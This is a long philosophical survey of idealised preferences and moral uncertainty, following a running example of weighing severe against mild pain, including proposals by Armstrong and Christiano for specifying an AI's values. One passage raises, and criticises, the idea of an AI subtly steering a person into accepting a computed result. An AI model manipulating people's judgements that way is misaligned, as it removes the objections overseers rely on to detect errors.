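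The obvious response is that theories based on actual desires give absurd results, such as that Lonnie should drink the milk. Enoch agrees that the results are absurd but thinks that giving the right answers isn't enough to justify a theory. If the only reason to idealise is to avoid bad answers, one must already have a standard by which they are bad. Enoch also considers Lewis's appeal to the ordinary practice of imagining something more fully when one isn't sure whether it is good. He says people do this because they tacitly believe in independent facts about value and hope to track them. He allows that the idealiser is better off if she admits to revising the ordinary concept of value instead of describing it. Sobel replies that most leading idealisers, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

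Sobel's main answer is that the idealisation has to get right what the option would really be like, and this isn't a moral fact. For example, careful testers who want to find out which ice cream a person likes best will cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that she responds to the flavours as they are. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win, or believing in a fact about which flavour she *ought* to like. Similarly, a person who wants to marry someone she badly misjudges wants, in a sense, the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. So anyone who thinks that desires create value has a reason to prefer informed desires, since they are more truly desires for their objects.

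Enoch answered this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel seems right that a subjectivist can explain why accurate information matters. Sobel's answer covers much less than most people want from an idealisation, though. It supports letting Ana learn what a severe pain is like, but it doesn't obviously support making her more empathetic or consistent, or ridding her of group loyalty, unless these changes also help her understand her options better. If she knows exactly what a foreigner's pain is like and still counts it for half, she isn't making a mistake about her options.

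Some distortions of moral judgement also have no clear counterpart in the tasting test. Varying the order of flavours works because toothpaste or a previous spoonful can change how the next one tastes. Philosophers who saw the Push case before the Switch case judged Switch more harshly, but they may have imagined diverting the boxcar just as accurately and compared it with something different. Accuracy about the options gives no reason to favour either their verdict or that of philosophers who saw Switch first.

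Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. Someone might idealise to find out what Ana already cares about, or to settle what she should care about when her attitudes conflict. A reason for doing one isn't automatically a reason for doing the other.

### Choosing among idealisations

Carlsmith's main argument concerns conflicts of this kind. He argues against *idealising subjectivism*, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation. The word "because" rules out the realist's reading, on which the idealised person merely detects what is valuable independently of her attitudes.

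He begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot that holds its goals. We can give Clippy as much knowledge as we like and check the slot to confirm that its values haven't changed. This makes Clippy easy to idealise, but doing so is fairly pointless, because anyone who wants to know its values can read the slot. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits, beliefs and principles, which idealising subjectivists hope to turn into something that specifies a person's values as the slot specifies Clippy's. They therefore can't require the idealisation to leave a person's values unchanged, since on their view her values *are* whatever the idealisation produces.

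Some procedures clearly don't count as improvements. A blow to the head might make Ana want to eat bricks, but nobody would call that one of her idealised values. Other cases are harder. Suppose a novel turns altruists into egoists without using falsehoods or bad logic. Ana is an altruist and knows it would convert her too. Reading it could be a kind of brainwashing, or it could show her a better way to live. After reading it she would believe the second, but that wouldn't show she was right.

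One possible test rules out influences that would have worked whatever their content. If a hypnotist could have convinced Ana of anything, the fact that he convinced her of egoism counts for little. But people become attached to their families and home towns in much the same way, and would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. Most of them don't regard those attachments as suspect. The test also fails to rule out the novel, which works because of its content.

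Carlsmith considers three possible sources of a standard for idealisation. The standard could be independent of the person's attitudes, and the most promising candidate of this kind is full information. Full information corrects factual mistakes, such as loving a "puppy" that is really an unconscious robot, but it can leave conflicts between moral beliefs unresolved. Someone might believe that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no relevant difference between the cases. He could learn every fact about children and suits and still not know which belief to give up. The same is true of Ana's three judgements about pain. Adding vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood might resolve the conflict, but each addition needs a defence that the facts alone don't provide.

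The standard could instead come from the person's *actual* attitudes, including her meta-preferences (preferences about her own preferences or how to revise them). Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, for instance, refers to what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. Carlsmith has three worries. First, people's meta-preferences also conflict. Second, it isn't clear why a wish not to have a spiteful desire should override that desire, when both are only desires. Third, if her meta-preferences set the standard, she can't be wrong about them, yet people do reject a method of reflection when they see that it would make them give up something they cherish.

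If Ana's actual attitudes can't settle which procedure to use, we could ask which one she would choose once idealised. But this is circular, because we have to idealise her somehow before asking. Requiring only that the person a procedure produces endorse it is far too weak a test. If Ana were brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, she may well approve of the brainwashing. We could also add more checks, such as having ten copies of Ana think for a thousand years while ten more approve each step, but then it is natural to ask why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, or add a second layer of checkers to supervise the first.

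This would matter less if most reasonable procedures gave the same result, and Carlsmith allows that they might. Michael Smith makes the bolder claim that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. Partial agreement would be useful too, just as the word "bald" is useful although nobody can say exactly how many hairs it allows. If none of Ana's plausible idealised selves wants to eat bricks or torture cats, then doing so would be a mistake for her, even if those selves disagree about much else.

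Where they do disagree, Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose, and that in choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to defer to that self. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it.

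This gives up much of the appeal of idealisation. People wanted a standard they could use to find out that they were wrong, and one they can decline at will seems less suited to that. Carlsmith doesn't claim to explain fully how such a choice can be more than arbitrary. But his argument still allows for ordinary mistakes. Lonnie would be wrong to drink the milk, because he already wants to feel better and milk won't help.

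### Planning one's own reflection

Trying to plan the reflection in detail, as Gloor does in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, makes it clearer what such choices would involve. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which determines the person's options, and a strategy, which is how she uses them.

His preferred environment is a comfortable house with unlimited time and an AI advisor that knows a great deal of philosophy and tries not to push any view. The person can talk to simulated historical figures and try out new emotions. She can also run simulated copies of her younger self to see what she would have believed if she had read Peter Singer before or after some other author. At the end, she has to write down exactly what she values, as a utility function or in any other form she likes.

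Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. A person with a conservative strategy protects certain convictions and reflects only on what they leave open. At the extreme, she has already made up her mind and gets nothing from reflecting. A person with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions. The procedure has to end with an answer, so every strategy has to become more conservative at some point. If moral realism were true, the right time for this would be when she could see the correct answer. Gloor thinks that realism is probably false and that no point is right for everybody.

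Open-mindedness requires decisions too. Ana would have to choose between reflecting alone, where loneliness could affect her conclusions, and reflecting with friends whose approval she wants. If she upgraded her mind, she would have to decide whether to trust the upgraded version. Gloor points out that desperation about the state of the world motivates many people's moral commitments, and that such commitments might never form in a peaceful house with the outside world on pause. She might also get tired of reflecting and settle on a view just to be finished.

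Having to make all these decisions weakens the case for postponing every other one. If Ana can be trusted to design a series of virtual-reality experiments on herself, it seems odd to say she can't yet be trusted to decide that cruelty is wrong, since she has far more experience with cruelty. But many past societies were confident about practices that now look appalling, and an early conviction would have stopped their members from noticing. Gloor accepts this as a strong reason to stay at least fairly open-minded, especially for people who suspect they haven't yet understood the options.

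He says that a person's values are *under-defined* if there is no uniquely correct way to identify what she values, even given everything there is to know about her. This might happen because she would still feel undecided after ideal reflection, or because she would reach a firm answer every time, but a different one depending on small details of the set-up. He compares it to wanting to be athletic. A marathon runner's body and a sprinter's both count as athletic, and someone who has only decided to be athletic hasn't yet chosen between them.

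Under-defined values aren't necessarily a problem. Ana may know that reflection could leave some questions open and not mind. Gloor thinks something has gone wrong only if she would have approached reflection differently had she understood this, for example if she held back from forming convictions because she assumed the right answer would eventually become clear. If she has no firm views, she may lose nothing by deferring to reflection in case all the procedures agree. But if she already has a view she cares about, she could give it up for the output of a procedure that might as easily have produced something else.

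### Ana at 100 and at 20

Ana's three conflicting judgements about pain (1 severe = 10 moderate, 1 moderate = 10 mild and 1 severe = 20 mild) show how this could happen. Suppose two researchers idealise her. Both give her all the medical facts, let her feel every grade of pain for a minute and require her final weights to be consistent. The only difference is that one asks for her weights within the hour, while the pains are fresh, and the other asks a month later, when she is calm.

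Within the hour, Ana finds it easy to compare severe pain with moderate and moderate with mild, and both of her 10s seem right. Severe and mild pain seem too far apart to compare directly, so she decides that her 20 was a guess, made when she had forgotten what severe pain is like. Her weights are 100, 10 and 1. A month later, she pictures one person in severe pain and a room full of people in mild pain, and 20 people still seems about right. She decides that dread had inflated her comparison between severe and moderate pain and gives that up instead, so her weights are now 20, 10 and 1. The clinic's first programme wins narrowly on the earlier weights and loses badly on the later ones.

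Neither idealisation looks like brainwashing. Answering within the hour preserves the best information about what the pains are like, which is Sobel's reason for idealising. But a defender of waiting a month could reply that severe pain had crowded everything else out of Ana's mind, so she had a poor grasp of the mild pains. Asking the idealised Anas doesn't help, because each endorses her own procedure. The Ana who answered within the hour thinks the other has forgotten what the pains were like, and the calm Ana thinks the other was still in shock. The actual Ana may also be torn, if she generally trusts her calm decisions but believes that comfortable people underrate pain.

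Giving her both sessions wouldn't necessarily produce one answer, because the order could matter. If she settles on 100 first, she may form views about hospital budgets and painkillers that depend on it. When she later pictures the room full of people, her leaning towards 20 conflicts with all of those views, so she dismisses it. If she starts with the room, she may build just as much on 20 and dismiss the vividness of the pain instead. Gloor suggests a similar mechanism, in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings them into equilibrium with her other beliefs. In that case, Ana's final weights depend on the order of the sessions, even though she has the same experiences and hears the same facts either way.

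Her idealised weights would still settle many questions. At either figure, relieving one severe pain is better than relieving 15 mild ones but worse than relieving 150. The figures give different answers only when one severe pain is weighed against between 20 and 100 mild ones. If her weight for a severe pain could be anything in that range, the clinic's second programme is better unless the weight is above 95. That might incline her towards the second programme, but only if she trusts the figures in the range roughly equally, and neither idealisation gives her a reason to.

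She can also stop asking what her hypothetical selves would think, and decide to be someone who gives severe pain a weight of 100. On Carlsmith's view, this would be a legitimate way to settle the question. A researcher extrapolating her judgements can't make that decision for her. He can report the range, or pick the hour or the month, but if he picks one, the weights will partly reflect his own view of how people should think about pain.

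## Procedures for computing an idealised weighting

Several researchers have tried to turn idealisation into a procedure that someone could carry out, or at least specify exactly. Stuart Armstrong combines a person's current preferences and corrects them using her wishes about her own values. Paul Christiano defines the answer as whatever she would conclude after an extremely long deliberation. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg, Vincent Conitzer and their colleagues fit a model to her judgements, then predict how she would judge without certain errors. Armstrong and Christiano wanted a goal to give an artificial intelligence, while Sinnott-Armstrong's group started from kidney allocation, but anyone could apply their procedures to Ana's views about pain.

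### Combining the preferences a person already has

The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes an approach in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

The inputs are what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A person has one when she compares two situations in her mental picture of the world that differ in a single respect, with everything else held fixed, and prefers one of them. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" expresses a partial preference, and so does Ana's feeling that a fellow citizen's pain matters more than a foreigner's. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.

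Armstrong examines a person's mental picture because choices alone can't reveal what the person wants. If Ana always gives the kidney to the patient with dependents, she may care about dependents and act sensibly on that preference. She may instead want to harm families and mistakenly do the opposite every time. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits her choices equally well, and Armstrong has argued that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Examining her mental states does rule it out, though Armstrong grants that he is assuming her preferences are those mental states.

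People don't have most of their preferences in mind at any given moment, so someone has to ask about them, but the questions can create new preferences. Armstrong therefore allows only short hypothetical questions that leave the person in a normal frame of mind. An interviewer may ask Ana to imagine living in space with her family, but may not prepare her with a long story about it. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations. Under these rules, the night Ana spent reading patients' accounts of pain would be suspect, although most idealisers would call it an obvious improvement.

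The next step is to group similar preferences and extend each group until it ranks every possible situation in one respect. A fear of mugging might become an aversion to violence and theft in general. The designer then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in a tolerable compromise. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous urges might do charity work and play violent video games.

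Suppose Ana has two preferences about foreigners. One counts their pain half as much as a citizen's and has a weight of 3. The other counts everyone's pain equally and has a weight of 1. If a citizen's pain has a value of 1 under both preferences, the weighted average for a foreigner's pain is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625.

Ana's meta-preferences idealise the weighting by raising or lowering the weights of her other preferences. Suppose she wishes she were free of national bias, and this wish cuts the weight of the first preference from 3 to 1. A foreigner's pain then counts for 0.75. It doesn't reach 1 because the meta-preference's own weight limits its influence. Armstrong wants this limit because he thinks a vague wish to live up to some formal standard shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person. He also accepts that, although the procedure removes preferences that rest on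 factual mistakes, a bigot who is content to be one gets a bigoted utility function.

Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. "Penalise all simple meta-preferences" is a simple meta-preference, so it would reduce its own weight. Armstrong avoids such loops by putting meta-preferences in an order and letting each one affect only those below it. He leaves self-referring meta-preferences as an unsolved problem.

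### What the designer still decides

Ana's preferences don't settle the common scale, among other things. The figure of 0.625 comes from counting a citizen's pain as 1 on both of her preferences. If a foreigner's pain counts for 1 instead, a citizen's pain counts for 2 on the first preference and 1 on the second. The totals are then 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 for a citizen and 3 + 1 = 4 for a foreigner, so a foreigner's pain counts for 4/7 as much as a citizen's, or about 0.57. Ana's preferences and their weights are the same in both calculations.

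The designer also decides how long a hypothetical question may be, how heavily to discount unfamiliar situations, how far a meta-preference can move a weight, and how long a period counts as the present. The length of that period matters because a short one picks up passing urges and a long one allows time for drift and manipulation. He might add up Ana's preferences about what sort of person she is, as he does her other preferences, or combine them so that the least satisfied one matters most.

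Armstrong acknowledges these degrees of freedom but hopes they don't matter much, because he thinks nearly any version would avoid disasters. For example, an AI might consider abolishing human contact because it is sometimes painful, but most people already have strong preferences against total loneliness, and those preferences would also count in the sum. This is a fair argument about catastrophes, but it doesn't help with Ana's pains, because neither 100 nor 20 is a disaster.

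His *Full toy model for preference learning* runs the procedure on a simple imaginary agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete. Working through the example made him suspect there is a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one he had proposed.

The extension step is probably the hardest. Someone who prefers "natural" products usually has in mind things that are healthy, traditional and don't pollute. In an unfamiliar setting, something can have only some of those qualities, and it becomes unclear which of them she wanted. Someone who values happy experiences can't extend that preference to every possible physical system without knowing which systems are conscious, and she can't learn this by sorting her answers by similarity. Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name of concept extrapolation. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart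 Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of extending the concept of mass after learning that special relativity is true. Physicists ended up with two concepts, rest mass and relativistic mass, which both agree with the old one at everyday speeds. A moral concept could similarly split into two that both fit a person's past judgements.

Finally, Ana may reject the result just because someone else worked it out for her. Armstrong suggests involving her in the construction, and raises the possibility of an AI subtly steering her towards accepting a result known to be fairly safe. But steering would remove her objections, which are one of the few signs that the procedure has gone wrong.

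### Defining the answer by a deliberation nobody runs

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, lets the person do the idealising herself. Indirect normativity, a term of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, means specifying values by describing a process that would arrive at them instead of listing them. Applied to Ana, the definition has these steps:

1. Construct a mathematical model of her brain.
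2. Specify a simulated environment for it, with powerful resources and as much time as she wants.
3. Let the simulated Ana deliberate, perhaps for centuries, and write down a utility function at the end.
4. Define the idealised weighting as whatever she writes.

Nobody could run this deliberation today. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, too many to write down, and nobody could count the primes below it. The definition still specifies exactly one number. The prime number theorem gives its approximate size, since roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below the limit is prime.

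Without running the simulation, someone could likewise reason about what the simulated Ana would write. For example, she would almost certainly not conclude that mild pain is worse than severe pain. The hope is that a capable AI could infer much more by studying people and asking them questions, and then act on its best estimate.

A mathematician can prove the theorem about primes and check the approximation by counting the primes below a million, but nobody has a comparable theorem about where Ana's thinking ends up. Researchers could give her a week to reflect and see whether they had predicted her answer, but success would be weak evidence that they could predict the result of centuries of reflection. An estimate of her final weights could therefore be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano didn't think his proposal was an adequate way to control an AI. He claimed only that it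 was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that was "not terrible".

Even the first step can fail. Suppose the designer records a great deal of Ana's behaviour and models her as the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe has a short description, the best specification of a person may consist mostly of that description. The designer would then have a program for the whole universe with Ana somewhere in it, but he needs a program for Ana alone to find out what she would think in a different environment.

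*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the modelling choices are themselves value judgements. For example, hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to suffer from hunger is part of what makes people care about others who suffer, which is a reason to keep it. One compromise would be to let the simulated person get hungry but make no decisions until she has eaten. The designer must also decide how long the simulation runs and whose brain it uses, and few people have strong intuitions about whether 200 years of deliberation is better than 500. The post allows that a model's moral views might settle in the long run whatever the designer chose. If they don't, the definition still returns one answer, and its precision makes the designer's influence easy to miss. In Ana's case, the designer would have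 to decide whether she writes down her weights within an hour of feeling the pains or a month later.

Christiano came to share part of this worry. He thought simulated people in such a strange setting might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones from ours. A later version of his proposal relies on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection. Each of them says what she wants her own future to look like and may pass harder questions to someone wiser, such as a later version of herself. He admits that, under this proposal, someone who comes to think a past decision was wrong may not want to report it, because she would never have existed if the AI had chosen differently.

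### Predicting judgements without the errors

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a procedure much closer to what researchers can already do. Researchers fit a model to people's choices between kidney patients, then use it to predict what each person would judge if she were not ignorant, forgetful, inattentive, confused, overly emotional or biased. Conitzer (2023) describes models of people's judgements as virtual voters, because they can produce verdicts on cases that those people never see.

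Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the corrections don't impose an outside standard, because people regard these influences as distortions even in their own judgements. Ana wouldn't defend a judgement by pointing out that she had misread the question. But a prediction of her corrected judgement could be wrong, so each correction needs to be checked.

The effect of ignorance is the easiest to check. The researchers predict how Ana's choices will change when she learns how long people survive on dialysis, then tell her and ask her to choose again. If the prediction is wrong, they learn something about why she counts waiting time. They still have to choose which facts to give her, because nobody can learn them all.

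Rewording a question, or asking Ana to explain the two options before she chooses, should expose a simple confusion, but it wouldn't show her which of her three judgements about pain to give up.

The researchers can check a correction for strong emotion by waiting until Ana is calm and asking her again. This shows whether they correctly predicted her calm verdict, but not whether that verdict is better. She gave 100 while the pains were fresh and 20 a month later, so it matters which verdict they use.

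Bias is easy to correct in the model, since setting the weight of nationality to zero removes its influence. To check the result, the researchers could show Ana new cases with the patients' nationality hidden, along with details that could reveal it, such as a name or first language, and compare her answers with the corrected model's predictions. A match would show that the model predicts her judgements when she doesn't know the nationality. Whether her usual judgements are biased *by her own standards* depends on what she says when asked directly whether nationality should count. If she says it should, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's argument does not justify removing it.

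Researchers also can't check a correction by asking Ana whether she agrees with it. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, several of them from the same group, reports an experiment in which participants answered 14 questions and then received a random assessment of their moral outlook, supposedly from an AI. Participants who read that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a longer life expectancy. The effect was stronger when the assessment supposedly came from expert psychologists.

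If a made-up assessment can sway people, Ana's agreement with a real one proves little. The researchers should record their prediction, keep it from her, give her the missing fact or the extra time, and only then compare the prediction with her judgement. The finding also poses a problem for using the models as advisers. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes a 2018 to 2020 project by Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong that aimed to collect large numbers of people's judgements and use them to help individuals judge better. In a more recent version of the group's approach, the person inspects and corrects her model while she is calm and has time to think, and the model later flags decisions that depart from it. This could make the model more accurate and help her discover what she thinks, but it could also lead her to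 adopt whatever judgements were in the model's first draft.

A correction can only be as good as the model it is applied to, and even a person's uncorrected judgements are hard to model. *Who Gets the Kidney* (2025) compares language models with people on simplified kidney choices. Additional training on human answers brought the models closer to people and made them more likely to give undecided answers, but they still did not give them in the right cases. A model with this fault would give Ana a firm idealised verdict in cases where further reflection would leave her torn.

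### Acting before reflection is finished

None of these procedures will give Ana a final weighting by the time the clinic has to set its budget. She could instead treat the weightings she might reach through reflection as rival moral theories, and act on each in proportion to her confidence in it.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule of this kind as their default. A theory's choiceworthiness function, c, gives each option a number for how strong the reasons for choosing it are. P(T) is the person's credence in theory T, her degree of belief in it on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is

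EC(A) = P(T₁) · c₁(A) + P(T₂) · c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) · cₙ(A)

and the rule is to choose the option for which this is highest. The theories don't have to be complete moral systems, so two sets of weights for pain will do.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who can donate to a malaria charity or support her relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that scores the charity at 1,000 and the relatives at 10, and 0.6 in a family-centred theory that scores them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 400 + 24 = 424 and the relatives' is 4 + 36 = 40, so she should give to the charity, even though she thinks the family-centred theory is more likely.

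The rule's main attraction is that it takes the stakes into account. People wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine but might be seriously wrong has a reason to avoid it if all she loses is a slightly tastier meal. Some philosophers would have her follow whichever theory she finds most probable, but that approach ignores the stakes and gives no answer when two theories are tied.

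Ana's metaethics determines what her credences are about. A realist can give a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a severe pain is 100 times as bad as a mild one. If Ana instead thinks that her values are whatever her reflection would produce, a credence would normally be a forecast of her own conclusions. But she already knows that she would say 100 within the hour and 20 after a month. She is unsure which procedure to trust, and if neither is the right one, there may be no fact for her credence to be about. She can still split the weight evenly as a compromise, but the seatbelt argument no longer justifies doing so, because that argument concerns a fact she doesn't know.

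### The choice of unit

Suppose a mild pain has a weight of 1, and Ana gives equal credence to weights of 100 and 20 for a severe pain. She must choose between relieving one severe pain and relieving 50 mild ones. The severe pain has an expected weight of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, which is more than the mild pains' total of 50, so she should relieve the severe pain.

Now let a severe pain count for 1. A mild pain then counts for 1/100 on the first weighting and 1/20 on the second, so 50 mild pains count for 0.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The average is 1.5, which is more than 1, so she should relieve the mild pains.

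Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Each weighting fixes only the ratios between pains, so "100 to 1" is the same view as "1 to 0.01". But the weighting with the larger numbers has more influence on the average, and that is the first weighting when a mild pain is the unit and the second when a severe pain is the unit. One severe pain is worth 60 mild ones in the first case and 33.3 in the second, so the choice of unit determines whether one severe pain counts as worse than any number of mild ones from 34 to 59.

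Outside that range, the choice of unit may not matter. For instance, the clinic's second programme scores higher than the first with either unit, by 250 to 180 if a mild pain counts as 1 and by 6.7 to 3 if a severe pain counts as 1.

Makins calls this the scale problem. It affects people who are certain of the right kind of theory and unsure only of a weighting. His example is someone convinced that scarce healthcare should favour the worse off, but unsure by how much. The natural zero that makes ratios between Ana's weights meaningful doesn't solve the problem, because it fixes where the scale starts but not the size of the unit.

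Ana could use a pain whose badness she is sure of as the unit. If she knows how bad mild pain is and is unsure only about severe pain, a mild pain should count for 1 on both weightings. But her two idealised selves disagree about which pains she has grasped properly, so she would have to side with one of them to choose the unit, and then she would hardly need the calculation.

Other proposals set the scale by a statistical rule. Ted Lockhart suggested rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for all theories. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss variance voting, which rescales the scores so that every theory has the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They intend it for theories whose units can't be compared in any other way, and argue that it gives every theory equal influence.

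With only two options and equal credences, both rules give a tie, because the theories have equal weight and rank the options in opposite orders. The table shows the results when the options also include doing nothing, and when they include a programme that relieves 200 mild pains as well.

| How the two weightings are put on one scale | One severe pain | 50 mild pains |
|---|---|---|
| A mild pain counts for 1 | 60 | 50 |
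| A severe pain counts for 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Equal range, list includes doing nothing | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Equal range, list also includes 200 mild pains | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Equal variance, list includes doing nothing | 1.71 | 1.83 |
| Equal variance, list also includes 200 mild pains | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Adding the larger programme reverses the ranking of the other two under both rules, although Ana learns nothing new about either of them. On the longer list, relieving 200 mild pains is the best option on both weightings and doing nothing is the worst, so equalising the range amounts to using a mild pain as the unit. She could avoid the reversals by computing the scale once, from a fixed list of every option that might come up. But someone would have to draw up that list, and the size of the programmes for mild pain on it could change the answer.

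Makins also objects that a theory with extreme numbers can dominate the calculation, a problem philosophers call swamping. Suppose Ana gives a credence of 0.01 to the view that a severe pain is a million times as bad as a mild one, and divides the rest equally between views that put the ratio at 100 and at 20. With a mild pain as the unit, one severe pain is worth about 10,059 mild ones, so a view that she is 99% sure is false determines nearly everything she does. With a severe pain as the unit, the figure is 33.7, almost the same as without the extreme view. Swamping results from the same sensitivity to stakes that made the rule attractive, and in Ana's case it also depends on the unit.

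His remaining objection is that many moral views supply no numbers. The Ten Commandments don't specify how much worse it is to covet than to work on the Sabbath. If Ana has some credence in an absolute ban on convicting the innocent, the formula has no number to multiply that credence by.

Makins attributes all three problems to the rule's omission of what the person wants. The rule uses the mathematics of decision theory, which is about how well an option serves a person's desires, but its numbers come from the moral theories. He would replace the question "how much value does this theory assign to this option?" with "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?". Ana would ask herself how strongly she would want to relieve the severe pain if it were 100 times as bad as a mild one, and how strongly if it were 20 times as bad. Both answers measure the strength of her own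 desires, so they should share a scale. She could also answer the question for the Ten Commandments, and her desires needn't be enormous just because a theory's numbers are.

This gives the calculation a unit. But the numbers now depend, as Makins intends, on how much Ana cares about morality compared with everything else she wants, which makes them less suitable for a purely moral weighting. They are also new felt judgements about hypothetical cases, so she might well give different numbers if she were asked the question about 20 first.

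## Whether different people's reflection converges

Suppose again that Ana's idealised weights for severe, moderate and mild pains are 300, 10 and 1, and Ben's are 20, 5 and 1. Some philosophers think that Ana, Ben or both must have made a mistake or stopped reflecting too early, because good reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. Others think that people with different starting values can reflect flawlessly and still disagree.

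### Taking on everyone's preferences

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who makes moral judgements and thinks them through will end up a utilitarian. Michael Smith (2025) retraces his argument in *The Ethics of Agency*. According to Hare, a person who says that killing John is wrong is really issuing a command not to kill him. She also commits herself to the same command in every case with the same non-moral features, whoever is in John's place. To find out whether she can accept this commitment, she has to imagine vividly what each option would be like for everyone it affects.

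In 1981 Hare added a principle that he took to be a conceptual truth. If Ana knows how strongly she would want something in a certain situation, then she already wants it, just as strongly, for the case in which she is in that situation. Suppose the clinic can relieve either one severe pain or 40 mild ones. The patient in severe pain wants relief with a strength of 60, and each of the others wants it with a strength of 1. Ana imagines being each of the 41 patients and acquires their preferences, which favour relieving the severe pain by 60 to 40. Ben's own weights favoured the mild pains by 40 to 20. But he imagines the same 41 people and acquires the same preferences as Ana, so he now agrees with her, and both have replaced their own weights with the patients' ratio of 60 to 1.

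The example assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences can be measured on the same scale. The bigger problem is Hare's principle, which few philosophers accepted. Ana may know that she would crave heroin if she were addicted, yet not want anyone to give it to her then. Hare could instead have called the principle a requirement of rationality, but Smith points out that Hare also held that people's basic desires are neither rational nor irrational.

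Without the principle, imagining other people's lives may still turn many people into utilitarians, but it isn't guaranteed to. Hare had earlier recognised two exceptions. He called people fanatics if they still wanted a different action done in all such cases after this exercise, and amoralists if they ended up with no desire about what should be done in all such cases. Smith objects that Hare's disapproval of the first group doesn't entitle him to call them fanatics. The label would apply to someone who has imagined everyone involved and still opposes convicting an innocent person to prevent a riot, and to many other ordinary opponents of utilitarianism.

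### What every ideal agent would want

Smith tries to get agreement from a thinner starting point, the idea of an agent. An agent can find out what the world is like and act to get what she wants. An *ideal* agent has both capacities fully, and robustly enough that she would keep them if circumstances were somewhat worse.

Ana's capacities tomorrow depend on what she does tonight, since she could deceive herself or drink herself senseless. If she refrains only because she happens not to feel like it, her capacities are fragile. An ideal agent must therefore have a standing desire to maintain her own capacities and not to interfere with their use. Her capacities also depend on other people. Ben could lie to Ana or lock her up, and she may need his help to develop her capacities in the first place. So ideal agents can exist only among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these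 capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that everyone has reasons to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else they want.

One difficulty is that Ana's security depends on *Ben's* desires. If everyone else wanted to help her and leave her alone, she could lack both desires towards them and still be quite safe. Smith's definition rules this out, because Ben wouldn't be secure with her around and so wouldn't be ideal either. But that only shows that she makes Ben less than ideal. His insecurity seems to be a defect in Ana as an agent only if she already has a reason to care about him.

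Even if the argument works, it does not fix the weights. In earlier work Smith claimed that all fully rational people would have the same desires. Here they share only two, and their other desires can differ. In his own example, extreme agony can stop someone from acting at all and very faint pain doesn't interfere with anything, but there is no exact point between them at which interference begins. When reasons conflict, the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses most resembles a world of ideal agents. Smith accepts that this resemblance is vague, and that the weights will almost certainly be vague too. Ana and Ben would agree that causing severe pain is worse than causing mild pain, but they could not use the argument to determine whether the ratio is 300 or 20.

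He hopes further reflection might make the weights more exact. If it doesn't, people can commit to particular weights or adopt social rules that fix them. For example, a hospital could settle on 50 to 1 and everyone could follow it. That would be a sensible way to coordinate, but people would be agreeing by convention, not because their reflection had converged.

### Three theories with one answer

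In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism agree. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) presents this as a defence of moral realism against the argument that moral disagreement is too deep for there to be moral truths.

Parfit argued that his versions of Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism support the same principles. The Kantian version supports principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, the contractualist version those nobody could reasonably reject, and the consequentialist version those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He reasoned that everyone has strong enough impartial reasons to choose the principles that make things go best, and that someone would have good reason to refuse any others.

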